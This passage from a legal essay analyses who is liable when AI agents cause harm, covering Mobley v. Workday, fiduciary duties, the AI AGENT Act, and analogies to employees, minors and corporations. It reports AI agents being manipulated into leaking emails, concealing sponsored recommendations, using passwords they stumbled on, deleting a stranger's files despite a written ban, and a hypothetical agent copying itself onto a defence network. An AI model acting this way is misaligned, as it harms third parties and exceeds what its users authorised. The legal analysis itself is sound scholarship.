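One American court has had to decide what role a software supplier plays when its customers hand work over to its product. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. According to the complaint, every application failed. He sent one at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

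The federal statutes apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that, as a software vendor, it was neither. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because it did not find workers for its customers. But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) held that Workday could be liable as its customers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the employer's traditional job of rejecting applicants or moving them forward.

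The legal agent in this theory is Workday, the company. Lin sometimes wrote of employers delegating functions to Workday's "tools", but did not treat any program as a legal person or a defendant. Lin reasoned that a company cannot avoid the statutes by using software to do the delegated job, and compared Workday to a benefits administrator in an older case that had used mortality tables which led to higher payments for men. If Workday were right, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer an automated system that made the same calculations.

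Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor whose tool secretly rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. The lawyer conceded that the employers would be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew about this, so without agency liability, apparently nobody would be liable for it. An appeals court had earlier refused to hold individual supervisors liable, reasoning that an employer who has to pay will quickly correct its own staff. Lin found that this reasoning did not apply to Workday because the plaintiff had not alleged that customers tightly controlled its tools.

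In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action that other applicants over forty could choose to join. Its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) rested on a question common to all of them, whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantages older applicants. The court did not decide that question, and no court has yet found that Workday discriminated against anyone.

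The case grew in June 2026, when Lin allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in their employment history. Workday responded that its tools look only at qualifications and do not make hiring decisions, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Workday failed to get permission to appeal immediately on whether the age statute allows applicants to claim for disparate impact, meaning a harmful effect on a group without proof of intent.

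On 10 November Workday asked the court to break up the collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It adds that each customer switches on and configures the features. Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026) reports that the hearing on the collective is due on 9 March 2027.

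Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software. If only those organisations could be liable, claimants would have to sue each employer separately over the same flaw, and many of the claims would be too small to bring. A claim against the vendor puts the whole cost of the flaw on the company that can fix it, which is the most promising feature of the case for incentives.

The photographer could not simply rely on the ruling, though, because it interprets statutes that mention agents and concerns a function those statutes regulate. Moving files is not a regulated function. Getting evidence from a developer can also be hard. Law360 reports that Workday does not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because attorney-client privilege protects the data. A developer that runs safety tests through its lawyers may likewise be able to withhold the results from victims.

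### Shadow principals

In Lin's theory, the vendor is its customers' agent. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (2025), the law professor Christina Lee argues that the companies that design, build and market AI agents are also a kind of principal, which Lee calls a shadow principal. Lee writes that these companies have a "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" over what the agents do, even while the agents supposedly act for their users, and that existing agency law has no adequate way to deal with them.

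The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a shopping agent whose developer has instructed it to favour shops that share revenue with the developer. The user never sees these instructions. If a human buying agent secretly took commission from sellers, the client could sue for disloyalty and recover the commission. The software agent has no legal duties, and the developer can say that it only supplied a product.

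Lee proposes keeping agency law but reworking its existing tools, including the duty of loyalty, to account for the developer's influence. This is better than pretending that the user is in sole charge. It would suit the shopping case well, because the harm there comes from the developer's hidden interest, and the natural remedy is to make the developer disclose that interest or give it up.

The proposal's benefit to the photographer is less clear. Agents owe loyalty to their principals, and the photographer is a stranger to everyone involved. A loyal agent might even be more likely to delete a stranger's folders for its user's benefit. The photographer needs the part of agency law that makes principals pay for their agents' torts. Treating the developer as a kind of principal could make it liable, but courts would then have to decide how much influence over an agent is enough for liability,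 because hosting companies and the makers of the tools that agents use have some influence too.

### Duties that software cannot perform

Cheong and colleagues are more pessimistic about agency law. They point out that it was built for pairs, one principal and one agent, while trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape an AI agent's behaviour. They also argue that AI agents cannot perform four of the fiduciary duties that human agents owe, meaning the duties of someone who has to put another person's interests first:

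- Loyalty requires the agent to serve the principal alone, but an AI agent also follows its provider's instructions and can be captured by outsiders. In one study that the paper cites, AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after someone other than their owner made the request sound urgent.
- Disclosure requires the agent to report what matters to the principal, but AI agents lack reliable insight into their own workings.
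- Care requires the competence of a comparable agent, but AI agents are unreliable and have no settled professional standard to meet.
- Obedience requires following lawful instructions and refusing unlawful ones, and AI agents routinely fail at both.

The evidence on loyalty is the most worrying because some of the failures benefit the provider. In another study cited in the paper, most of the 23 language models tested as shopping advisers recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship.

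This is a good argument against telling people that their AI agent is a fiduciary, but a weaker one against making a company pay for what the agent does. An employer's liability to outsiders has never depended on whether the employee was loyal or competent, and incompetent employees cause most of the claims.

*Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the argument, comes close to this position. Its example is LitAI, a literary agency that uses AI agents to pitch new authors' books to publishers. The software cannot be the author's legal agent, and it cannot be LitAI's subagent either, because a subagent must be personally liable to the author. The only plausible option left is that LitAI is the agent and takes full responsibility for what its software does. This is much like *Mobley*, where the legal agent is also a company. The remaining problem, according to the paper, is that companies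 like LitAI can use their terms of service to reduce what they owe.

### The AI AGENT Act

A bill in Congress would prohibit that. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. The bill mainly concerns consumer agents that shop or manage accounts. Large online platforms would have to give these agents access on the same terms as their users, and the agents' providers would first have to join a register run by the FTC.

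The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, would give agents duties close to those of a human fiduciary. An agent would not be allowed to benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm or depart from the user's directions. It would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep records that the user can see. No contract or terms of service could waive these duties.

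The draft words them as duties of the software itself, which can't pay a fine or appear before the FTC. A separate clause therefore requires the provider to take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, and attributes "a pattern or practice of violations" to the provider. A provider is anyone who operates or offers such an agent, including people who run one for themselves. The FTC could remove a provider from the register and seek penalties. Each affected user would count as a separate violation, so a provider with thousands of users would have good reason to comply.

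A company that trains a model and sells its own shopping agent would be a provider. If a start-up builds the agent on someone else's model, the start-up appears to be the provider, and the company that trained the model has no evident duty under these clauses. So in one of the most common arrangements, the definition leaves out the company best able to change the model's behaviour.

The bill would not decide who compensates a victim. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill does not allocate losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent acts without authority. The photographer would gain little from it, because most of its duties protect the agent's user. The retailer's storage service may also be too small to count as a large platform, a category the draft limits to platforms with more than 50 million American customers. The bill went to the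 Senate Commerce Committee. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and Warner will have to reintroduce it.

### Reaching the developer through its customers

If the law treats only the retailer as the employer, the photographer can still sue the developer for negligence or, where the law allows it, for a defective product. But the photographer would then need the evidence about training that vicarious liability was supposed to make unnecessary. Unless such a claim succeeds, the developer bears the loss only if the retailer passes it on.

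The retailer could use its contract to pass the damages on to the developer. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to require terms on security, logging and liability from the suppliers of their agents. A large bank can probably get them, but a furniture shop has to accept the supplier's standard terms, which may well make the shop liable instead. The retailer could also ask a court to make the developer contribute to the damages, but it would usually have to prove that the developer was at fault, which is the problem of evidence the photographer would otherwise have faced.

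Gabison and Xian give the economic argument for allocating the risk by contract. Once the law is clear about who is liable, the parties can bargain to assign the risk to whoever can manage it at the lowest cost. They add that developers may resist open-ended liability because they cannot foresee every use of their agents. That objection is fair for a model that anyone can download, but a developer that rents out an agent can monitor its use, forbid some tasks and charge more for risky ones.

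The bargain also fails if the retailer cannot pay. An indemnity (a promise to cover someone else's liability) may be worth little to a bankrupt retailer, and the photographer was never a party to it. If both companies were employers, as in *Viasystems*, the photographer could collect from the developer, which would then bear the risk of its customer's insolvency. That would give the developer a reason to check what its customers let their agents do, as well as to train the agents better.

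## What follows if an AI agent is treated like a minor?

Parents teach children how to behave, watch over them and gradually let them do more alone, and companies do something similar with AI agents. At common law, parents usually don't have to pay for what their children break, though many people assume they do. A parent is not liable for a child's tort just for being the parent, so the victim has to show that the parent was careless.

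In *Ellis v. D'Angelo* (1953), the California Court of Appeal considered a babysitter's claim against the parents of a four-year-old boy. Flora Ellis alleged that the boy knocked her to the floor soon after she arrived to babysit him for the first time, breaking bones in both her arms and wrists. She also alleged that his parents knew he habitually attacked people and had not warned her. The court confirmed that California parents are not vicariously liable for their children's torts. But it let her claim against them proceed, because parents can be liable if their own negligence made the injury possible and likely.

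On that claim, the parents could be liable whether or not Salvatore had committed a tort. The court thought a child of four could intend to hit someone but was too young to be negligent. The comparison with minors avoids the main legal obstacle to the comparison with employees, which was that an AI agent cannot commit the tort for which its employer would have to pay.

### Known habits and loaded guns

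Under California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 428. Parental Liability (Nonstatutory)* (Judicial Council of California, 2025), a victim must prove that the parent saw the dangerous behaviour or knew of habits that put other people at unreasonable risk, was able to control the child, and failed to take reasonable care. A judgment cited with the instruction bases liability on the "ability to control the child, rather than the relationship as such".

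Courts that followed this rule would not have to decide who an AI agent's real parent is. The developer and the furniture retailer could each be liable for failing to use the control they have. The developer of an open model could readily defend itself on the ground that it cannot recall the copies.

The photographer would still have to prove knowledge, much like the victim of a dog bite. The Restatement's rule for parents is a little more demanding than its rule for dog owners, because it covers a parent who "knows or should know" that the child needs controlling, which implies a duty to make reasonable inquiries. A developer that had never tested its agent might be liable under that wording. Under California's instruction, the test is what the parent actually knew, which again favors companies that don't look.

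Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, cites a cyberbullying case in which parents had a continuing duty to supervise their child once they had notice of what the child was doing online. Hilbert thinks the same duty should apply to companies after they release an AI system. On that view, a developer that learned from an incident report that its agents used stray passwords could not wait until the next version to address the problem.

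A related rule, negligent entrustment, makes people liable for handing something dangerous to someone unfit to use it. The Family Law Deskbook's *Direct Liability of Parent* (2014) lists four elements under Missouri law: the recipient was incompetent because of age, inexperience, recklessness or some other reason; the owner knew or had reason to know this; the owner entrusted the item to the recipient; and the owner's negligence combined with the recipient's conduct to cause the harm. A father who knows his son drives recklessly and still lets him drive can be liable for a crash his son causes.

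The retailer entrusted its agent with a login, but the agent found the administrator's password in the contractor's note. *Ellis* discusses an older case in which a father left a pistol in a drawer and his seventeen-year-old son shot someone with it. The father was not liable, because nobody had shown that the boy was reckless or unfit to have access to a gun. If the password is like the pistol, the retailer is liable only if it had reason to know that its agent might use a password it came across. Retailers will find that harder to deny as reports of such incidents accumulate.

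Negligent entrustment is probably the most useful rule in this area of law, because it makes companies think about permissions before anything goes wrong. It could also apply to a developer that supplies a powerful agent to a customer it knows is incompetent. But applying the rule doesn't require comparing an agent to a child. Its four elements come from a Missouri case against a car and truck rental company.

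### California's cap

Most American states have statutes that make parents pay for some of their children's torts without proof that the parents were careless, usually up to a low limit. California's statute covers a minor's wilful misconduct and makes the parent or guardian with custody and control liable together with the child for up to $56,400 per tort. The California Rules of Court set that limit from 1 July 2025 in *Liability Limits of a Parent or Guardian Having Custody and Control* (2025). If the child injures a person, the parent is liable only for medical, dental and hospital expenses, according to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes*.

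A $56,400 bill would alarm most families, but a large developer would hardly notice it. The photographer might still not recover the value of four years' work. Applying the statute would also reopen the argument about whether an AI agent can act wilfully.

According to Plaintiff Magazine's *Bad parenting does not always equal tort liability*, a California parent can be held vicariously liable for the whole loss only if the child is proved to have been acting as the parent's agent. North Carolina courts apply a similar rule, restated in *Moore v. Crumpton*, under which a father is liable if he approved the child's acts or if the child was his servant or agent. If a son causes harm while delivering parcels for his father's shop, the father is therefore liable under the ordinary law of employers and principals, because the son works for him.

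### Strict liability in France

In 1989, twelve-year-old Sébastien Bertrand rode his bicycle onto a main road in front of a motorcycle. The motorcyclist, Domingues, was hurt and claimed compensation from Sébastien's father. French courts had until then let parents escape liability by proving that they had not been at fault in raising or supervising the child, and the father wanted the chance to prove this. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, refused in *Bertrand v. Domingues* (1997). It held that only *force majeure* (roughly, an unforeseeable and irresistible outside event) or the victim's own fault could excuse a parent.

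French judges have since made the rule stricter. Under the Cour de cassation's *Assemblée plénière du 13 décembre 2002* (2002), the victim need only show that the child's act directly caused the damage, even if the act was not wrongful. A law published in the Journal officiel, *LOI no 2025-568 du 23 juin 2025* (2025), then wrote parents' strict liability into the Civil Code and dropped the condition that the child must live with them. Parents now stay liable unless a court or public authority has placed the child with someone else.

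A French-style rule would suit the photographer, because proof that the agent deleted the folders would be enough. The court would not ask what anyone knew or what a careful clerk would have done. Even under the old condition, the courts held that parents stayed liable for a child who had lived with his grandmother for twelve years by private agreement. If the developer counted as a parent and not as a breeder, it likewise could not end its liability by delivering the agent to a customer under a contract that made the customer responsible.

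The French rule seems to create weaker incentives. Scattolin (2025), in *Loi n° 2025-568 du 23 juin 2025*, explains that the family's liability insurance, usually part of its home policy, pays the victim however serious the child's conduct was. Parents therefore bear little of the cost. The 2025 law tries to change this by letting the insurer reclaim up to €7,500 from a parent convicted of neglecting parental duties in connection with the damage. Scattolin doubts that it will achieve much, because prosecutors will struggle to prove that a parent's neglect led directly to the child's offences, the insurer may choose not to claim, and some of the families have very little money.

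Insurance would probably weaken the effect of strict liability less for developers than for parents, because a developer whose agents do thousands of jobs a day will soon have a record that insurers can use to set premiums.

### The German rule and a boy who shared music

German law falls between the French and American positions. Section 832 of the Civil Code, as translated in LawEuro's *German Civil Code (BGB)*, makes a person with a legal duty to supervise a minor liable for damage the minor unlawfully causes. The supervisor can avoid liability by proving that the supervision was adequate or that the damage would have happened anyway. Germany treats keepers of working animals almost the same way.

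This reversal of the burden of proof would help the photographer, because the retailer and the developer have the logs and test results. Hilbert similarly proposes that if an AI system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, the company should have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

The reversal helps less when courts accept light supervision as adequate. In the Bundesgerichtshof's *Morpheus* (2012), four record companies sued the parents of a thirteen-year-old boy who had used file-sharing programs on his computer. Investigators had found 1,147 audio files offered through the family's internet connection. The parents said they had repeatedly discussed illegal downloads with their children and forbidden them. The father also said he checked the computer every month, although an icon for one of the programs was on its desktop.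 Two lower courts held the parents liable, partly because a real check would have found the programs.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice reversed the lower courts. It held that parents of a normally developed thirteen-year-old who generally obeys them do enough by explaining that file-sharing is illegal and forbidding it. They do not have to inspect the computer or block the software unless they have concrete signs that the child is disobeying.

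This would be a bad rule for AI agents. A retailer could write "never use a password you have not been given" into its agent's instructions, do nothing more until it saw signs of trouble, and owe the photographer nothing. Such instructions did not stop PocketOS's coding agent, and the omnibus company was held liable despite its written ban.

The German judges had good reason to be lenient, because the Civil Code requires parents to respect a child's growing ability and need to act independently, and routine searches of a teenager's computer would conflict with that. A retailer can log everything its AI agent does without harming anyone's development. The court also accepted that supervision must be closer where the danger is greater, as with traffic or fire, and a German court could perhaps treat access to strangers' data the same way. It would be simpler to adopt the burden of proof from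 the rule for parents but not its standard of supervision.

### A twelve-year-old in a motorboat

A minor who is sued personally is usually held to a lower standard of care than an adult. The court asks what a child of the same age, intelligence and experience would ordinarily have done. In the English case of *Mullin v Richards* (1998), two fifteen-year-old schoolgirls were fencing with plastic rulers when one ruler snapped and a piece blinded one of the girls in one eye. The court held that the other girl was not negligent, because an ordinary girl of fifteen would not have foreseen the injury. German law does not hold children under seven responsible at all, though a child with enough money may still have to pay where fairness requires it.

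The allowance has limits. In *Dellwo v. Pearson*, decided by the Supreme Court of Minnesota in 1961, Jeanette Dellwo was fishing from a boat when a twelve-year-old boy crossed behind her in an outboard motorboat. Her line caught in his propeller, her reel broke apart, and a piece of it went through her glasses and injured her eye. The trial judge told the jury to compare the boy with other children his age, and the jury found for him.

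The Supreme Court ordered a new trial, at which the boy would have to meet the adult standard. It reasoned that people who see children playing with tricycles can expect childish behaviour and keep clear, but people on a lake cannot tell whether a child is driving an approaching motorboat, and usually could not protect themselves even if they knew. The court applied the adult standard to cars, aeroplanes and powerboats. It left open whether to adopt a broader rule from a draft of the Restatement, which would cover any activity that normally only adults undertake and that requires adult qualifications.

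An agent doing professional work should get no allowance for immaturity, for much the same reasons. The photographer had no way of knowing that software was moving the retailer's files, and could have done little about it. The broader rule fits even better, since businesses don't normally let children administer storage accounts. English law is equally strict with adult beginners. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner driver had to meet the standard of a competent driver, even though everyone in the car knew she was learning.

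It would also be hard to decide how much allowance to make for an agent's immaturity. A child's age is a rough guide to what the child can do, because most children develop in a similar order. A model's age is almost no guide to its abilities, since a newly released model is often more capable than one that has been in use for two years. An agent may also write better code than most professionals but fail to notice that a folder belongs to someone else. Even if courts could measure maturity, a lower standard for immature agents would reward developers for releasing them early.

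The case for making some allowance for an agent's inexperience is strongest when everyone affected by a test has agreed to take part. A company that signs up to try an experimental agent on its own files knows the agent may make mistakes, and the company can keep backups. That is a reason to reduce the damages the company can recover, but not those owed to a stranger who never agreed to the test.

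### Buying for oneself and buying for someone else

Minors can usually cancel their contracts. A fifteen-year-old who buys an expensive guitar on credit, for example, can generally back out of the deal, but the seller normally cannot. This rule protects young people from their own inexperience and from adults who would exploit it. Minors may still have to pay a reasonable price for necessaries such as food.

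A minor who buys on someone else's behalf can still bind that person to the contract. If a music shop sends a teenage boy to a wholesaler to order ten guitars, the shop has to pay for them. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, almost anyone can act as an agent, even if they couldn't make the same contract for themselves. The shop chose to send a teenager, so it bears the risk that he bargains badly. The boy ordinarily owes the wholesaler nothing.

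Only the shop's side of this suits AI agents. An agent has no savings to protect and will not start adult life in debt. If the retailer could cancel any purchase by arguing that its agent was immature, it could keep the good bargains and escape the bad ones, and suppliers would soon stop dealing with agents. Under the rule for minors who act for others, the retailer would have to pay for storage that its agent bought with authority. American legislation on electronic contracts already produces a result close to this.

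The rule doesn't settle what an agent has authority to do. If a bright fifteen-year-old had agreed to the 24,000-franc sponsorship that Sebastian Heyneman's agent accepted, a court would still have to decide whether Heyneman had authorised such a payment, or had led the organisers to think he had.

### Who has proposed the comparison?

The idea of raising a machine like a child is as old as the field of AI. Hilbert quotes Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science, on the need to experiment with teaching a "child-machine" and see how well it learns. In 2016, Scherer turned the idea into a legal proposal. AI systems would start with very limited rights and gain more as they "mature", provided they were not "naughty". Their owners would be liable, perhaps even criminally, for harm the systems did in their care, which is much stricter than how the common law treats parents.

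In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robots, which is better known for raising the idea of electronic persons. Parliament also suggested that a trainer's responsibility should increase with the robot's autonomy, its ability to learn and the length of its training. It distinguished skills a robot gains through training from those it picks up through its own learning, and insisted that for the time being a human had to be responsible. The resolution was a non-binding request to the European Commission.

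The Parliament was right to connect responsibility with training, since whoever trains an agent has a large influence on what it does when it meets an obstacle. But the length of training is a poor measure, because a developer that spent an extra three months teaching its agent to leave other people's passwords alone would increase its own responsibility. The line between training and self-learning has also become hard to draw, because developers now let models try tasks repeatedly and reward the attempts that succeed. If an agent learns in this way that using passwords it finds helps it complete tasks, it has taught itself to do so, but the developer chose the tasks and the rewards.

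Hilbert bases a liability scheme on that last point. People choose the objective of every machine-learning system, and other people then select its data, deploy it, give it instructions and supervise it. Hilbert compares the objective to the language and values that parents pass on, training to schooling, the deployer's settings to school rules, and a user's prompt to an instruction from a coach or a friend. Hilbert writes that "It takes a village to raise an AI" and argues that each person involved should be liable according to how specific their intentions were and how foreseeable the harm was.

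The scheme is useful because it gives the developer, the retailer and the office manager separate duties, but family law supports it less than Hilbert suggests. Common-law parents may be liable for failing to restrain a child they know to be violent, but courts do not normally make them pay for teaching poor values. French courts once held parents liable for faults in a child's upbringing, but since *Bertrand* they no longer consider upbringing. The developer's early choices, which matter most in Hilbert's scheme, correspond to the part of parenting that courts are least willing to judge.

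*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers making an AI a limited legal person with a guardian to manage its affairs, as guardians do for children and for New Zealand's Whanganui River. A guardian's main duty is to the ward, so guardianship offers the photographer very little. It also fails if the guardian disappears and leaves an "orphan" AI.

### Why the law is gentle with parents

The comparison does describe some good practice. A sensible retailer would start its agent on copies of files, check the results, and let it move originals, and later delete them, only after it had done well. Courts could treat that kind of gradual trust as part of reasonable care. It works best if the retailer resumes close supervision whenever the developer replaces the model, a change that has no parallel in parenting.

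But the law is lenient with parents for reasons that don't apply to developers. Children have to take some risks to grow up, and a parent who had to pay for every accident might keep them indoors. Courts are also reluctant to intrude on family life by requiring close supervision. Unlike parents, developers can choose what kind of agent to create, test it thousands of times, and delay or cancel its release if it isn't safe enough. They also charge for its use, while most parents make no money from their children. If damages make an agent unprofitable, the developer can withdraw it, and society loses much less than it would if people stopped having children.

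Parents also lose control of a child gradually, but by the time their responsibility ends, the child is an adult who can earn money, buy insurance and pay damages. An agent that becomes more independent does not become more able to pay. Desai and Riedl warn that the more independence people attribute to software, the more companies will try to limit their liability for it. If a developer could declare its agent a legal adult, it could use that to limit its own liability. The photographer would then have a claim against an agent with no income or property, unless the law also provided for the agent to have its own money, as it does for companies.

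## What follows if an AI agent is treated like a corporation?

If the law treated the retailer's AI agent like a company, the photographer could sue the agent itself. The agent would have a registered name and its own money, and a court could order it to pay for the deleted folders. Under the rules on animals, employees and minors, the victim usually has to seek payment from someone else.

### What incorporation does

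A corporation is a legal person separate from its owners, so it continues when they sell their shares or die. Black (2016) treats this separateness as one of the corporation's two key features. The other is limited liability, which caps what the owners can lose.

Both features mattered in *Salomon v A Salomon & Co Ltd*. Aron Salomon, a boot manufacturer, sold his business to a company in which he held nearly all the shares and his family held the rest. The company failed, and its liquidator wanted him to cover its debts. Judges in the Court of Appeal had dismissed the company as a myth and a fiction. The House of Lords held that the company was a real legal person and that Salomon was not liable for its debts.

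Limited liability is easier to justify when the creditor is a lender than when it is an accident victim. A bank that lends to a small company can ask the owner for a personal guarantee or charge more interest, but a cyclist hit by the company's van had no chance to bargain. The cyclist can at least sue the driver as well, because employees remain liable for their own torts, but there is no driver to sue if software drives the van.

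### Two taxis to a company

A taxi owned by Seon Cab Corporation hit and injured John Walkovszky in New York. Seon owned two heavily mortgaged taxis and carried only the legally required $10,000 of liability insurance on each. William Carlton and two others had organised Seon and nine more companies like it (Lenz and Newman, 1967, *Corporations—Stockholders' Personal Liability*). Seon could not cover the damages, so Walkovszky also sued the driver, the other nine companies and their owners.

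In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), New York's highest court dismissed the claim against the owners by five votes to two. Courts can make owners pay a company's debts, which is called "piercing the corporate veil", but New York did so only when the owners had disregarded the company and were really carrying on the business themselves. That test came from Cardozo's opinion in the 1926 streetcar case, in which he also warned about metaphors. Carlton and his partners had observed the formalities, and the law allowed them to carry the minimum insurance. The majority thought that if the minimum was too low, the legislature should raise it.

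In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, Judge Keating wrote for the two dissenters that the owners had deliberately given the companies too little capital and continually drained their income. He would have made shareholders who take part in running such a business personally liable when its capital cannot meet liabilities "certain to arise" in the ordinary course. Owners would have kept their limited liability if the business had started with adequate funds and lost them in bad times. Keating relied partly on a California case about a girl who drowned in a public swimming pool. The company that operated the pool had never had any substantial assets, and the California Supreme Court treated that as a ground for holding one of the company's organisers liable.

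Keating's rule gives owners a much better incentive. Under the majority's rule, an owner who expects accidents does best by dividing the fleet into the smallest companies the law permits. Even the companies' most valuable property, their taxi licences, was hard for victims to reach. A buyer had to take on the seller's liabilities, so a bankruptcy trustee would probably abandon the licence, as Lenz and Newman explain. The company could then keep its licence and emerge from bankruptcy no longer owing Walkovszky the judgment.

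Walkovszky tried again with a complaint alleging that the owners were running the fleet in their individual capacities. The New York Appellate Division allowed this complaint in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1968). One judge dissented because he saw no new facts showing that the owners had moved their personal money in and out of the companies. The companies' lack of funds was the reason Walkovszky needed to sue the owners, but it was still not enough by itself to make them liable.

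Carlton's arrangement was small for the taxi trade. In the New York Supreme Court's *Teller v. Clear Service Co* (1958), the owners of a taxi fleet had formed 150 companies. The court inferred that they wanted to limit what each victim could recover to a small bond and the two taxis of the company that caused the accident.

Splitting a fleet of AI agents into separate companies would cost even less. Each taxi company needed at least a taxi and a licence, while a developer could register a company for every agent and give it only a login. The photographer might then win a judgment against a company that has no money to pay it.

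As a remedy, Lenz and Newman suggest that where the same people own and control many small companies in the same business, a court could treat the companies as a single enterprise, without having to find that one was the agent of another. A thousand one-agent companies that share an owner, a model and a set of servers would be an easy case. This rule works only if the enterprise as a whole has money, and in Walkovszky's case it would have added only twenty mortgaged taxis to what he could claim against.

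### The Roman slave's fund

Roman law had a form of capped liability long before modern companies existed. A slave could not own property, but a master could let a slave manage and trade with a fund called the *peculium*. Someone who did business with the slave could sue the master, ordinarily for no more than the fund was worth. The cap did not apply if the master had authorised the deal.

Chesterman's *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) reports that Andrew Katz and Ugo Pagallo have both compared AI agents to slaves trading in this way. Pagallo called the arrangement a "proto-limited liability company". In a modern version, the retailer might put £5,000 into an account for its agent, and suppliers could check the balance before dealing with the agent.

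The *peculium* is a poor precedent for the photographer's claim, because it capped only debts from business dealings. When a slave damaged a stranger's property, the master had to either pay for the damage or hand the slave over to the victim. If the retailer handed over one copy of an AI agent, it would lose nothing, since it could start another, and the photographer would have no use for the copy. Chesterman adds that a modern legislature could create capped funds for AI, but that long-discarded slavery laws are not the best argument for doing so.

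### Electronic persons

The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robots asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" in the long run, responsible for compensating for the damage they cause. The resolution listed this as one option alongside insurance and compensation funds, and did not explain where an electronic person would get the money to do so.

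More than 150 specialists in AI, law and ethics opposed the idea in an open letter to the Commission in 2018. They thought it overestimated what robots could do and would let manufacturers escape responsibility. The Commission never proposed such a status, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself adopted a resolution on AI liability that rejected legal personality for AI systems.

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the main legal objection in 2017, in *Of, for, and by the People*. They warned that people would use artificial persons as liability shields. One of their examples was the International Tin Council, which a group of states had created to stabilise the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985 with enormous debts, and the English courts held that its creditors could not recover from the member states because the debts belonged to the council, a separate legal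 person.

Chesterman cites this warning and applies it to a self-driving car. If the car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim against the car, which owns nothing. Diamantis's position here is consistent with the proposal to treat algorithms as a corporation's employees, because under that proposal an existing company pays.

Scherer has the best argument on the other side. An AI system that keeps learning after it is sold may do things its maker could neither predict nor control. If the maker is strictly liable for all of them, it may restrict what the system can learn, and so lose the unexpected solutions that make AI useful. The liability cap Scherer had in mind would therefore cover designers and manufacturers as well as owners.

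Scherer's limit would protect more people from liability than company law does. Limited liability protects the shareholders of a taxi company, but a manufacturer that sells the company a taxi with bad brakes is still liable. Scherer's limit would protect the manufacturer too. The worry about restricting what systems can learn is also less persuasive for an agent with access to strangers' files. The photographer would want a developer to respond to the threat of damages by making such an agent more predictable.

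American case law offers little support for recognising AI as a legal person. In *Artificially Intelligent Persons*, Banteka (2021) examined court decisions since 1809 that recognised artificial entities as legal persons. The judges gave varied reasons, and Banteka concluded that their reasoning does not extend to AI. This is a stronger argument against judges granting AI legal personality than against legislatures doing so. Chesterman argues that most legal systems could grant it, that none has to, and that for now none should.

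### A company that software runs

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in a series of articles from 2014 that software might not need a new legal status, because American company law could already provide a legal shell. His argument depends on the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners can write almost any rules into its operating agreement.

A founder forms an LLC in the ordinary way, adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides, and then withdraws, leaving the company with no members. Under some statutes, such a company would normally dissolve after a time, but Bayern argued that the agreement could provide otherwise, or that two such companies could own each other. The software would control a company that is a legal person, though it would still not be one itself.

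No court has settled whether this works, and parts of company law conflict with it. Delaware, for instance, requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons, though an LLC need not have directors. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note that Wyoming and Tennessee have moved partway toward Bayern's approach by recognising organisations that govern themselves through software. They also report that Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, wanted to ban companies run by algorithms, arguing that they would be used mainly for crime.

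A company without owners would be even worse for the photographer than one of Carlton's, because a court that wanted to pierce the corporate veil would find no owner to hold liable. Someone must have set the company up and given it a model and some computing power, but that person may be hard to find and no longer in control.

### Which AI did it?

Arbel and colleagues propose a different kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. AI agents would run it, but identifiable humans would have to own it. It is meant to solve the problem of working out which AI caused the harm, which comes before the question of who pays.

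In their opening example, set in 2030, an AI agent offers to improve a household's slow internet and the user agrees. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult another company's model, and a group of small open models examines nearby routers. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. The small models no longer exist. The surviving systems insist that they followed the user's instructions, and the decision is logged under a version of the agent that nobody claims.

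Copying makes it unclear how many agents there are. If an agent is copied seventeen times, the original and its copies start out identical, but each copy has its own task and builds up its own memory. One could therefore count them as one agent or as eighteen.

Copies of the same model can even be rivals. Arbel and colleagues imagine that one copy is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. If both draw on the same budget, a rule that treats them as a single agent because they share a model will lead to mistakes about what each is trying to do.

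Systems can also combine. In the household's case, models from several companies contributed to the plan that used the contractor's network, and perhaps no single model made the decision. A group's members may change while it works, as a developer updates one model and somebody rewrites another's instructions, until none of the original group is left. Other groups last only a few minutes. Inspecting the models afterwards does not help much, because nobody can reliably read an agent's goals from the numbers that make up a model.

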